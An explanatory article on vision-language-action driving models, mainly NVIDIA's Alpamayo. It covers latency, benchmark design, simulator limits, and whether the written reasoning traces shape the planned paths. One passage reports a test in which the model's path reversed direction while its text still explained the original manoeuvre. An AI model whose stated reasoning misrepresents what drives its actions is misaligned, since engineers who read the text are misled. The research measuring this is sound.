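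| Alpamayo-R1's baseline, no text | RTX PRO 6000 | 29 ms | 0.4 m | 1.0 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, with text | RTX PRO 6000 | 99 ms | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |
| TacitVLA driving model, no text | H100 | 127 ms | 1.8 m | 4.2 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, accelerated | RTX PRO 6000 | 151 ms | 2.1 m | 5.0 m |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | DRIVE AGX Thor | 160–190 ms | 2.2–2.6 m | 5.3–6.3 m |
| TacitVLA study's model with text | H100 | 269 ms | 3.7 m | 9.0 m |
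| Alpamayo 1.5, as released | RTX PRO 6000 | 717 ms | 10.0 m | 23.9 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, accelerated | Jetson Thor | 944 ms | 13.1 m | 31.5 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, as released | Jetson Thor | 3,770 ms | 52.4 m | 125.7 m |
| Alpamayo 1, as released | DGX Spark | about 4 s | 56 m | 133 m |

NVIDIA's researchers give 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds, 70 of which it spends writing text. The public version, Alpamayo 1, is much slower. Li and colleagues measured 704 milliseconds on the same type of card. It wrote about 56 tokens per second, whereas NVIDIA's figure implies about 570. A smaller model, fewer images or better-tuned software could explain the gap. NVIDIA's timing table doesn't give the model's size, and most of the paper's experiments used two cameras, while the released model uses four.

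In the TacitVLA study, generating text took 53% of the time of each call for driving and 70% for a robot arm, both on a single H100. For Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA gives one time range for the whole process from camera pixels to trajectory. This range is the most relevant figure for a production car because it comes from in-car hardware, but it doesn't separate out the time spent on text.

An extra 142 milliseconds, the cost of text in the TacitVLA driving model, matters most when a car has barely enough room to stop. Suppose that the version without text would stop the car just short of a pedestrian. The version with text starts braking later and hits the pedestrian at a speed of

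u = √(2 · b · v · Δt)

Here b is the braking rate, v is the initial speed and Δt is the extra delay. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed is about 19 km/h if the car was going 50 km/h, and 29 km/h if it was going 120 km/h.

A model that takes longer to plan could still be safer overall if its reasoning made the car slow down beside a row of parked vans several seconds before anyone stepped out. Sudden hazards don't allow this early response. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) cites Wang Liang, chief R&D architect at Baidu Apollo, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis. Wang said the car has about a thirtieth of a second to decide when a child darts across the road or a pedestrian falls in its blind spot. In the table, only Alpamayo-R1's baseline, which writes no text, is fast enough, at 29 milliseconds.

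### Cutting the delay

Adaptive reasoning saves time in routine scenes but not in difficult ones that need a reasoning trace. Li and colleagues instead sped up every stage of Alpamayo 1.5, cutting its total time on an RTX PRO 6000 from 717 to 151 milliseconds.

Some of the delay occurs because the graphics processor runs hundreds of small operations for each plan and often sits idle while it waits for the next instruction. Recording the whole sequence and replaying it in one go, and merging some of the operations, cut the total to 513 milliseconds.

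The model also repeats work on its images. At each step it receives four frames per camera, three of which it already had at the previous step. Reusing their cache entries cut the time for processing the inputs from 229 to 72 milliseconds. But the old entries don't quite match the new step, and the error of a single planned path rose by about 0.3 metres until the researchers retrained the action expert. The text was less affected, because each new word depends mainly on recent tokens. A trace can therefore stay about as good while the planned path gets worse.

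Li and colleagues sped up the writing itself with speculative decoding, in which the two-layer draft model proposes a block of eight tokens and the large model checks the whole block in one pass instead of producing the tokens one by one. This cut the writing time from 171 milliseconds to 58.

The researchers found that the action expert's updates change sharply at the beginning and end of the path calculation but hardly at all in the middle, so they reused an earlier result for four of the eight steps. This cut the stage from 114 to 48 milliseconds. Storing each of the language model's weights in four bits cut another 25 milliseconds from the combined total. They kept the action expert at higher precision because rounding affects it more.

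The combined changes raised the minADE6 error from 0.77 to 0.84 metres but lowered the error of a single path from 1.71 to 1.57 metres. The text still comes before the path, so any influence it had on the path remains. But the accelerated model needed nearly a second on Jetson Thor, which helps explain why NVIDIA built the much smaller Alpamayo 2 Edge for cars.

A car that needs several candidate paths can also save time by using one reasoning trace for all of them. Alpamayo 1 normally writes a separate trace for each path. *Latency Analysis* reports that writing one trace for all six paths and speeding up the action expert together reduced the time on a DGX Spark from 13.3 to 4.1 seconds. With the shared trace, the minADE6 error rose from 0.725 to 0.743 metres, but the paths looked about as varied as before, so the separate traces had probably contributed little to the differences between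 them.

The same paper points out that a slow reasoning model can run alongside a lightweight planner that handles the immediate driving. A four-second delay might then be acceptable for advice about the route ahead, although a car moving at 50 km/h would travel 56 metres before the advice arrived.

### The dispute over world models

Some companies consider language an unnecessary step. They prefer world models, which predict how a scene will unfold, such as where a cyclist will be in two seconds if the car pulls out.

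Fast Technology's *Breaking up with Ideal Xiaopeng, Jin Yuzhi* reported in late August 2025 that Jin Yuzhi, the head of Huawei's car technology unit, had said in an interview that Huawei would not follow the VLA route. KrASIA's *Nothing is free* quotes Jin as saying, "It looks like a shortcut, but it's not the ultimate solution." Huawei's alternative, which it calls "world action", turns sensor data into driving actions without a language layer.

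According to DoNews, Jin also compares VLAs to students who memorise a bank of exam questions and then can't handle complex or sudden situations. The column quotes a similar view from Cao Xudong, CEO of the driving-software company Momenta. Cao argues that VLAs inherit a training focus on meaning, which is not what driving needs most. He sees language as extra help for a system that already drives well, and thinks it rarely fixes one that drives badly.

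Jin's criticism applies most directly to models that have to put everything into words. In Alpamayo, visual information can affect the planned path without being turned into text, so the model's designers can accept much of what Jin says about language and still want a reasoning trace.

The carmakers XPeng and Li Auto took the other side. After Li Auto announced that its VLA was ready for production, XPeng's founder, He Xiaopeng, said he knew of no Chinese manufacturer except XPeng with a genuine VLA instead of "just a deformed version", according to All About Industries.

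By 2026, some of the companies were combining the two approaches. According to DoNews, Liu Xianming, who leads XPeng's general intelligence centre, said at that year's CVPR computer vision conference that carmakers did not have to choose between them. Before it outputs an action, XPeng's X-Mind predicts how the scene will develop, so its chain of thought consists of predicted scenes instead of sentences. Shan Jizhang, CEO of the chip company Black Sesame, called a VLA combined with a world model the most likely route for the industry and said it could surpass human drivers.

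Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei itself have also built a model that combines a VLA with a world model. *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a technical reason for combining them: VLAs often lack an explicit model of how the scene changes over time, which limits how well they can anticipate events, while world models can generate plausible futures but have difficulty evaluating them.

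Baidu's Wang describes a different use for the company's world model, which is to test the driving software in simulation. A world model can make the surrounding cars react to what the software does. Older simulators replay a recorded drive, so the other cars move the same way even if new software changes lanes a second earlier than before. Baidu otherwise relies heavily on road testing. According to Gasgoo, each new version of its software covers more than 700,000 kilometres with a safety operator before it carries passengers. A company could use a world model to test driving software with or without written reasoning.

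These speakers all work for companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, and none is an independent safety engineer. They explain where their companies are investing, but they don't compare crash rates between the two approaches.

World models would also make predictions that people can check. If a model predicts that a cyclist will move left, software can compare the prediction with the camera images two seconds later. Camera images can't confirm an explanation like "slowing because of the cyclist" in the same way, because the cyclist may be there without having caused the braking. However, a predicted image doesn't show which part of the scene affected the decision, and a planner may not use the prediction at all, just as it may not use written reasoning.

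## Tests on recorded drives, with and without reasoning

If written reasoning improves driving, a model that learns to explain its decisions should plan paths closer to those of a competent driver. To check this on recorded drives, researchers must compare models that share a design and training data and differ only in the reasoning.

Comparisons of released models don't meet that standard. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested several released models on rare scenes such as road closures, accidents and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 had an average error of 2.5 metres, against 10.9 metres for UniAD, an older end-to-end model that writes nothing. But AutoVLA, which was also designed to reason in words, had an error of 22.1 metres. The models differ in size, training data and much else, so these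 figures can't show how much of Alpamayo 2's lead comes from reasoning.

### Naming the manoeuvre and explaining it

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* compares three copies of one pretrained driving model, all fine-tuned on the same clips. One copy learned only to plan the path, one learned to write meta-actions first, and one learned to write a full Chain of Causation trace first. The test recordings came from regions excluded from the training data.

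The table gives the minADE6 error in metres at six seconds.

| Scenes | Parameters | Route given | Path only | Meta-actions and path | Full reasoning and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.5 billion | Yes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 billion | Yes | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 billion | No | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary | 3 billion | No | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |

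On hard scenes, full reasoning cut the error by 0.126 metres, or nearly 13%. Meta-actions alone cut it by 0.066 metres, so about half of the gain came from naming the manoeuvre. This split is rough because a reasoning trace also describes the manoeuvre, and "nudge right to avoid the barriers" gives more information about the path than "steer right".

The gains were smaller on ordinary scenes. With the route given, full reasoning cut the error by 4.8%, and meta-actions alone gave about a third of that reduction. Without the route, full reasoning cut the small model's error by only 0.016 metres, and meta-actions alone slightly increased it. Perhaps a model without the route sometimes outputs the wrong turn and then plans a path to match. Full reasoning helped the larger model more, cutting its error by 7%, and meta-actions alone gave most of that reduction.

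In separate tests, NVIDIA's researchers cut the error by 11% by replacing a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one, and by 13% by training on 500,000 video segments instead of 100,000. Those tests used general driving scenes, so they are only loosely comparable with the results on hard scenes, but they suggest that the reasoning traces helped there about as much as a much larger model or several times more video.

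Unlike the path-only copy, the copy with full reasoning learned from the traces during training and wrote a trace before each path during the test. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences reduced the error.

### The best of six paths

Counting only the best of six paths can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the recorded driver turned right at a junction. A model produces five paths that go straight on, each with an error of about 9 metres, and one that turns right, with an error of half a metre. Its minADE6 is half a metre, but a car has to follow one path, and this model would most likely have driven straight on.

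*Alpamayo-R1* also gives the error of the most likely path, but for a different experiment. Before reinforcement learning, a 0.5-billion-parameter model with full reasoning had an average error of 2.12 metres, more than twice the best-of-six errors in the table. Reinforcement learning with all three rewards reduced it to 1.94 metres. On recorded drives, NVIDIA compared the matched models only by minADE6, so those results don't show that reasoning improved the path the car would have taken. NVIDIA's simulator comparison of the path-only and full-reasoning models tests this more directly.

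Reasoning could lower a best-of-six error just by making the six paths more varied. If the decision is "yield" in some traces and "go" in others, one of the resulting paths is more likely to match the recording. This probably explains only a small part of the gain, since using one trace for all six of Alpamayo 1's paths barely raised the error.

### Planning from the car's recent motion

A model can also match a recording without working out much about the scene, because cars tend to keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built the DriveMind dataset to find out which inputs driving models depend on. It has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives with detailed labels for lanes, traffic lights and road users.

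Each sample keeps the camera images separate from three kinds of text input: the car's current state (such as its speed), its past motion and its navigation goal. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning from the labelled scene and the path the driver went on to take, with instructions not to mention the future. People checked about 5,000 samples and had two regenerated.

The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model several times, leaving out different inputs or the reasoning. They tested each version on 200 examples from each of 14 types of scene. The table gives the results for three-second plans, scored from 0 to 100. In the closed-loop test, the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

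| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| No images, no reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Reasoning, but no past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m |
| Reasoning, but no past motion or current state | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m |
| Reasoning, but no past motion, current state or navigation | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

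Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference to how well the model planned. Removing the text about motion and navigation cut the open-loop score by 38 points.

The result was the same in harder scenes, such as lane changes and turns. There, the model without images scored 91.5 and the full model 91.3, while the version with reasoning but without the text inputs scored 44.2. A model without images can plan a turn if it is given the destination and past positions that already curve to the left.

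Song and colleagues call their explanation the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis: current training methods produce models that plan mainly from shortcuts, such as past motion, and write the reasoning as a by-product. They tried two changes to the training method, and neither raised the open-loop score. It stayed at 92.3 after they added reinforcement learning, and it was 91.6 when they trained the model to reason first and plan afterwards.

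The open-loop score tolerates large errors. A three-second plan counts as a miss only if it strays more than 6 metres from the recorded path at some point, and the model loses points for average error only when that error exceeds 8 metres. A plan that ran 5 metres to one side throughout, more than the width of a traffic lane, could still score 100. But the ADE column has no such thresholds, and it also shows no benefit from reasoning.

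The large drop without motion inputs is also to be expected. Any planner needs the car's current speed, and the model can't get it from a grid of still camera views. The more worrying result is that a model given the speed gained nothing from the images.

### Where the attention goes

Song and colleagues also looked inside one of the models that wrote its reasoning. They added up the attention weights, which set how much each earlier token's stored values count, that the path tokens gave to each kind of earlier token:

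share of M = attention from the path to M / attention from the path to all earlier tokens

Here M is a group of tokens, such as the images or the reasoning. In the last layer, 27% of the path's attention went to the text about motion and navigation, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. While the model was writing its reasoning, 12% of its attention went to the images, so the reasoning drew more on the images than the path did.

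The researchers take this as evidence that the reasoning and the path are almost entirely disconnected, but 19% is a substantial share, and in the early and middle layers the reasoning received more attention than the motion and navigation text. Attention weights also don't show how the final path would change if the tokens changed, because a token with a large weight may have little effect on the path, or the reverse.

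### A false sideways speed

The researchers therefore also tested what happens when a motion input is wrong. They told the model that the car was drifting sideways at a small fraction of its forward speed, while the images stayed the same. They then measured how far the end of the planned path moved, relative to how far the false drift would have carried the car:

R = average of ‖p − p′‖ / (δ · v · T)

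Here p is the original endpoint, p′ is the new one, δ is the false sideways speed as a fraction of the forward speed v, and T is the length of the plan. R is 0 if the false reading had no effect and 1 if the endpoint moved as far as the reading implied.

For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a δ of 0.1 would drift 3 metres in three seconds. At this δ, the model's R was 2.17, so in this example its path ended about 6.5 metres away. Even at a δ of 0.02, R was 1. GPT-4o, which the researchers hadn't trained for driving, had an R of 1.35 at a δ of 0.1.

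In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also changed direction. In every sample they inspected from the model that wrote its reasoning, the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction while the path went the other way, so an engineer who read only the text would not have noticed the error.

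A real car could hardly drift sideways at a tenth of its forward speed, so the training data probably contained nothing like this reading. Some reaction to it is unsurprising, and other software in a real car might reject the reading. Still, in this test the images and a correct trace were not enough to keep the path on course.

These experiments leave some doubt about the role of the reasoning in normal conditions. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that comparing separately trained models can't show whether one model's path depends on the content of its written reasoning. A model trained with reasoning might use it, while a model trained without it might find another way to do equally well.

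### How much the cameras matter

A model that plans well on recorded drives without camera images may still need them when it drives. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Impromptu-VLA, a 3-billion-parameter model, in both settings. It plans from one front camera image and text describing the car's state and its last three seconds of motion. The researchers damaged or removed the image without retraining the model.

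Removing the image raised the average error on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset by 7%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. It lowered the safety score by 15% in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that sets up likely collisions. The gap was wider when the researchers kept the image but reduced its resolution by 90%, which raised the error on recorded drives by less than 3% and lowered the safety score by 32%.

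One simulated scene had a stationary car in the way. The model began to slow down when it had the image, but without the image it kept to its course, close to the path the human driver had taken when there was no obstacle.

The simulator results are noisy, however. The model did worse with a blurred image than with none, which makes little sense unless the blur misled it. When He and colleagues cut the image's internal representation into large blocks and shuffled them, the safety score rose by 8%. They suggest that the disorder made the model drive more cautiously. The model also crashed in 77% of scenarios with an intact image, so there was little room for its driving to become less safe.

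DriveMind's result for images doesn't hold for every driving model. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that camera images and past motion have the most influence on the paths Alpamayo 1.5 plans, while its written reasoning has no measurable influence.

### What a recording gives away

In an open-loop test, the motion history comes from the human driver and may already contain part of the answer. Suppose a driver travelling at 50 km/h sees a pedestrian and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Half a second later, the test gives the model the car's recent motion, which already shows the braking, and asks for a plan. A model that continues the braking will match the driver almost exactly, even if it hasn't detected the pedestrian.

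When the model is driving, no human driver has already started to brake. The car's history shows a steady 50 km/h, and continuing that motion takes it towards the pedestrian. A model that scores well on recorded drives by continuing the car's past motion could therefore cause a collision when it controls the car.

A short test can make the benefit of reasoning harder to see, because past motion predicts the next second or two very well. If a driver brakes 1 metre per second squared harder than the recent motion suggests, the car ends up 4.5 metres from the predicted position after three seconds and 18 metres after six. In NVIDIA's hard scenes, full reasoning cut the error by 8% at three seconds and nearly 13% at six. DriveMind's plans and closed-loop scores covered only three seconds. In that time, a car that starts with a human driver's position and speed can often just hold its course.

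A model's average score also depends on which scenes are in the test. According to Wagner and colleagues, going straight and making regular turns account for about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes. A model could fail in most of the remaining scenes and still have a good average.

An average can also hide where an improvement came from. NVIDIA's gain of 0.126 metres on hard scenes could mean that reasoning moved every path slightly closer to the recording, or that it corrected a 6-metre mistake in 2% of scenes and did nothing in the rest. The second would matter more for safety, but the average minADE6 would be about the same in both cases.

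Open-loop tests also leave out the consequences of a plan. Other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the model outputs, so a plan to pull out too early never makes another car brake, and the model's errors never compound.

Wagner and colleagues measured how well open-loop results predict driving in a simulator. The average distance from the recorded path had a correlation of −0.45 with the closed-loop score, so it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between scenarios. They also devised a score from 0 to 10 that covers several acceptable or unacceptable manoeuvres in each scene, as well as comfort. Its correlation was 0.59, so it still accounted for only about a third of the variation. *Alpamayo-R1* itself warns that good open-loop results don't guarantee reliable driving.

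### Reasons the planner cannot read

Lu and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, designed their TacitVLA study to separate the effect of learning from traces from the effect of reading them. They trained three versions of a driving model with 3.9 billion parameters. One learned without reasoning. Another learned to write traces that its action expert could read:

π(a | o, z)

The TacitVLA version learned from the same traces, but the researchers hid them from its action expert:

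π(a | o)

TacitVLA's action expert never uses the reasoning text, so any advantage TacitVLA has over the version without reasoning must come from training. If the version that reads the text does better than TacitVLA, that further advantage must come from the reading.

The training data consisted of 3.8 million driving events with short Chain of Causation labels. All three versions used two front cameras and the car's past motion, and none received the route. The researchers tested them on 1,434 recorded segments, then ran each version three times in each of 441 simulated 20-second scenes.

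| Measure | No reasoning | TacitVLA (reasoning hidden) | Reasoning read |
|---|---|---|---|
| minADE6 on recorded drives | 1.166 m | 1.116 m | 1.140 m |
| Scene score in simulation | 46.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| Scenes passed | 50.1% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| At-fault collisions | 6.9% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Off-road events | 9.5% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Distance per at-fault collision or off-road event | 0.87 km | 0.87 km | 1.01 km |

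Learning from the traces raised the scene score by about 6 percentage points, but letting the action expert read them didn't raise it further. On recorded drives, TacitVLA had the lowest error of the three. In the simulator, the model produced one path at a time and drove it, so those results, unlike the best-of-six error, reflect the path it would really have followed.

The collision and off-road results are less clear. TacitVLA did no better on them than the version without reasoning, while the version that read its traces did somewhat better. Lu and colleagues say that both reasoning versions caused fewer at-fault collisions, but for TacitVLA the difference is 0.2 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The version that read its traces had at-fault collisions in about 24 of the 441 scenes, compared with about 30 for each of the others. That difference could be chance,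 but a real safety benefit from reading the text would also show up in at-fault collisions.

Lu and colleagues report the variation between repeated tests of the same trained networks. Their figures don't include the uncertainty from training, although training the same version again could produce a network that drives slightly differently.

### Learning from reasons without writing them

*nuReasoning* (2026) supports the main TacitVLA result with different data. The researchers collected about 105 hours of difficult driving in American cities, including many roadworks, and added labels that explain the scenes. They trained matched models on the recorded paths with different kinds of reasoning labels, then tested them with written reasoning turned off.

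The planning score, out of 100, combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and similarity to the human driver. The model that learned only from paths scored 65.0. Adding all the reasoning labels raised the score to 73.1 and cut the ADE by about 20%, from 1.94 to 1.56 metres, even though the model wrote no reasoning. The gain was smaller in NVIDIA's comparison on hard scenes, which used the more lenient best-of-six measure.

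Much of the improvement didn't depend on labels that explain decisions. Labels about the driving decision alone gave a score of 70.9, while labels about scene layout alone gave 70.6 and a lower ADE. This fits the idea that labels help by giving the network more to learn from. Adding labels about alternative actions and their risks to the decision labels raised the score by another point.

The researchers also trained a version that wrote its reasoning before planning and gave the text to the planner. It scored 70.2, slightly below the 70.9 scored by the model that learned from decision labels but wrote no reasoning. It also took more than eight times as long as that model to produce each plan.

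Wagner and colleagues removed the reasoning from released models without retraining them. This is a harsher test than the one in TacitVLA, because the models had learned to plan with the reasoning available. When the researchers hid the trace from the trajectory decoder, average error fell from 3.30 to 2.95 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 2.51 to 2.44 metres for Alpamayo 2. AutoVLA also improved slightly when the researchers stopped it from writing its reasoning. These changes are small, and some are close to the variation between runs, but they give no sign that the models needed the text. Alpamayo 2's lead over UniAD on these scenes did not come from the decoder's access to the trace.

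### Why the studies disagree about training

In *DriveMind*, Song and colleagues found no benefit even from training on reasoning, while Lu and colleagues and *nuReasoning* found a clear one. This is most likely because *DriveMind*'s tests left almost no room for improvement. A model given the car's speed, past motion and destination was already within 0.33 metres of the recorded path on average, so better knowledge of the scene could hardly reduce the error further.

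The models had less help in the other tests. TacitVLA had no route, and its plans covered 6.4 seconds. *nuReasoning* centres each clip on a moment when the driver had to make a decision. NVIDIA places its Chain of Causation keyframes just before the driver acts, so the car's past motion reveals less about what the driver does next. DriveMind includes some difficult scenes, but also many in which the car is waiting in traffic or following another vehicle. It also has only 50,000 reasoning examples, compared with TacitVLA's 3.8 million. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so the importance of each is uncertain.

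NVIDIA's original results fit the same explanation. Reasoning helped most on hard scenes and over longer plans, where past motion predicts the car's path less well. The model was trained on reasoning traces and also wrote them, so its gain could have come entirely from training.

Developers can also train a good planner without reasoning labels. *NoRD* (2026) describes a VLA trained without them and with at least 60% less data than comparable reasoning models. After a modified form of reinforcement learning, it was competitive with leading models on two driving benchmarks, including Waymo's. The benefit of reasoning labels in one training method may therefore shrink when developers improve another part of the training.

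The content of the traces could also matter. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its traces from a conventional rule-based planner instead of from an observer's explanation of a human driver. The planner records the safety limits that applied, the manoeuvres it evaluated and the path it chose, so the traces describe how it actually reached its decision. On a benchmark generated in a simulator, these detailed traces cut the three-second error of a model with three cameras from 0.47 to 0.26 metres.

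That is a much larger improvement than NVIDIA found with its Chain of Causation traces. A trace that works through several manoeuvres might give a planner intermediate results that it couldn't easily compute itself, in which case the planner could benefit from reading the trace as well as from training on it. The improvement might also come from rule-based planners being more regular than people, which makes their choices easier to learn. Testing which explanation is right would require repeating the TacitVLA comparison with these rule-based traces, using one model whose planner can read them and one whose planner can't.

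## Tests in simulators where the model drives

In a closed-loop test, any effect of reasoning on the driving, good or bad, has time to build up. NVIDIA tests its reasoning models this way in AlpaSim, its open-source simulator.

### Steering through a recorded street

AlpaSim rebuilds a street in three dimensions from a recorded drive. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs, each with its own position, size, colour and opacity. Software adjusts the blobs until images rendered from the original camera positions match the recorded video. AlpaSim can then render the street from positions the real car never occupied, such as a metre further left.

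NVIDIA describes the test as a loop in which the simulator renders the view, queries the model, applies its action and renders the next view. The model outputs a path, so a controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow it. A simplified vehicle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, then calculates its new position. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the loop ran ten times a second, so a 20-second scene took 200 plans. The car followed only the first of the 64 points in each plan before the model made a new one.

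Small errors become visible over that many plans. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and heading one degree too far left is 3.5 metres off course after 20 seconds, unless the model corrects the car's direction.

### Seventy-five hard scenes

*Alpamayo-R1* compares a model that writes full reasoning with one fine-tuned on the same data to output only a path. Both drove through 75 scenes of 20 seconds each without being given the route. A run ended as soon as the car left the drivable area or had a close encounter with another road user. The scores in the last two rows are the average distance driven between these events.

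| Measure | Path only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between events | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
| Distance between events, at fault only | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

NVIDIA presents these results as a 35% reduction in off-road driving and a 25% reduction in close encounters. In a set of 75 scenes, off-road driving fell from about 13 scenes to 8, and close encounters from about 3 to 2.

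The overall distance between events rose by about a third, but the at-fault distance barely changed. This is puzzling because the paper's at-fault score excludes only close encounters from behind, so fewer departures from the road should have raised it too. The uncertainties are large enough that noise could have masked a real improvement in the at-fault score or produced much of the improvement in the overall score.

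Changing how the model generates its path had a much larger effect on the at-fault score. In NVIDIA's comparison, the distance between at-fault events rose from 0.59 ± 0.17 kilometres with path tokens to 1.27 ± 0.34 kilometres with flow matching. Those models received the route, so their scores aren't comparable with the ones in the table. Still, the way a model generates its path may matter more in this simulator than whether it writes its reasons first.

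### How many scenes a fair comparison needs

The off-road ranges in the table, 14 to 20% and 9 to 13%, don't overlap, but they may understate the uncertainty. If the ± figures come from repeating the same 75 scenes, as they do in the study by Lu and colleagues, they don't include the variation due to the choice of scenes. If we treat the scenes as a random sample of hard driving, with separate samples for the two models, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 5.6 points, which is quite consistent with no true difference.

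A standard formula gives the number of independent scenes each model would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. For off-road rates of 17% and 11%, n is about 520. For close encounters at 4% and 3%, n is about 5,300, because the formula divides by the square of the difference, which is only one percentage point.

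Running both models on the same scenes can lower these numbers. Some scenes are so easy that both models pass, and some so hard that both fail, and neither kind helps to tell the models apart. With separate sets, one model might get more of the hard scenes by chance. With a shared set, that can't happen, and only the scenes where the models disagree count:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

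In this version, b is the share of scenes that only the path-only model fails, and c is the share that only the reasoning model fails. If both models leave the road in the same 8% of scenes, b is 9%, c is 3%, and about 250 scenes are enough. If both have close encounters in the same 2% of scenes, the number of scenes needed for close encounters falls from 5,300 to about 2,300.

NVIDIA tested both models on the same 75 scenes, but that would be too few to rule out chance even if the reasoning model left the road only in scenes where the other model did too. In that case, the models would differ in about five scenes, all in favour of reasoning. If the models were equally safe, five differences would all favour the same model one time in 16. Even with this overlap, the comparison would need about 120 scenes.

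Alpamayo's plans start from random numbers, so the same model can pass a scene on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but doesn't test the model on any new streets.

Small test sets are common. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) reports closed-loop results on 60 AlpaSim scenes, so a single scene changes a success rate by 1.7 percentage points. Lu and colleagues ran 441 scenes, which makes their gain in scene score from training on reasoning fairly credible. But confirming the drop they found in at-fault collisions with written reasoning, from 6.9% to 5.5%, would take about 4,650 independent scenes per model.

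### What the simulated street leaves out

The other road users in these tests repeat their recorded movements, so a driver who would have braked to let the car in keeps going, and a vehicle behind may hit a car that the model stopped correctly. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the model without reasoning collided in 16.1% of scenes but was at fault in 6.9% of scenes. The model that wrote and read its reasoning caused fewer collisions, but its total was slightly higher, at 16.9%.

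When traffic follows a script, results depend heavily on the simulated car's timing. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 35 at-fault front collisions where they knew when the human driver had reached the same place. In 31 of them, the simulated car got there before the human, typically by 2 seconds. Making the car stop exactly where the human had, and for the same length of time, brought no clear improvement. The scoring ignores traffic lights, so waiting at a red light doesn't improve the score, and if the car then sets off a little late, a replayed vehicle hits it from behind. A model that correctly identified the red light in its reasoning could therefore get a worse score for stopping.

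AlpaSim's images are also least reliable where the car has strayed furthest from the recorded route. *AETHER* (2026), which describes a rival simulator, attributes this to the recording, which limits what the software can reconstruct, while a closed-loop test keeps taking the car into situations the recording never covered. For example, if a parked van was filmed only from behind and the model steers past it on the other side, the simulator has to fill in the missing surfaces, and the model may react to a smear that no real camera would see.

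To limit this problem, NVIDIA's researchers excluded any event that happened when the car was more than 4 metres from its recorded path. This also excludes some of the most serious errors, such as swerving across two lanes and hitting something there. Neither model was given the route, so either might also have taken a different road at a junction, and anything that happened more than 4 metres from the recorded path would have been excluded. Whether the exclusion helped or hurt the reasoning model depends on which model strayed more often. In the 2026 AlpaSim challenge, a similar departure, 4 metres or more outside the route corridor, scores zero.

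The study by Lu and colleagues also seems to leave out the delay caused by writing the reasoning. The version that read its own reasoning took 269 milliseconds per plan, yet it supplied a new plan for every 100 milliseconds of simulated time. The simulated clock apparently stopped until each plan was ready, so the test measures any benefit of the text but not the effect of the delay on driving.

NVIDIA's researchers also picked the 75 scenes, as demanding situations that require complex reasoning. Such scenes are a sensible place to look for an effect, but the result can't give a failure rate for ordinary driving. Scores also vary greatly with the choice of scenes. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 on its own selection of reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim, and the model got through all of them without a collision or leaving the road. Its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1,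 scored 55.0% on the challenge's public scenes, according to figures from the organisers that Lu and colleagues cite. The models and scoring rules differ too, but a number like "100% safe" clearly doesn't carry over from one set of scenes to another.

### The 48.9% gain of Alpamayo 2 Edge

NVIDIA reports a larger closed-loop improvement for Alpamayo 2 Edge. Reinforcement learning in simulation raised its driving performance by 48.9% over the best version without that training. Both versions can reason, so the improvement measures the effect of reinforcement learning rather than the effect of reasoning.

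The training takes place in AlpaGym, a system that runs the model through AlpaSim scenes and scores each run. NVIDIA's guide to AlpaGym gives an example for the older Alpamayo 1.5:

reward = progress − 10 × [collision] − 5 × [off-road] − 0.01 × distance from the recorded path

This formula does not depend on the text. For Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA also used rewards from a model that grades reasoning, so better traces could have contributed to the gain. Finding out would require comparing four versions of the model, with and without reasoning and with and without reinforcement learning. If reasoning made no difference to the gain, reinforcement learning would improve the model by about the same amount with reasoning as without it.

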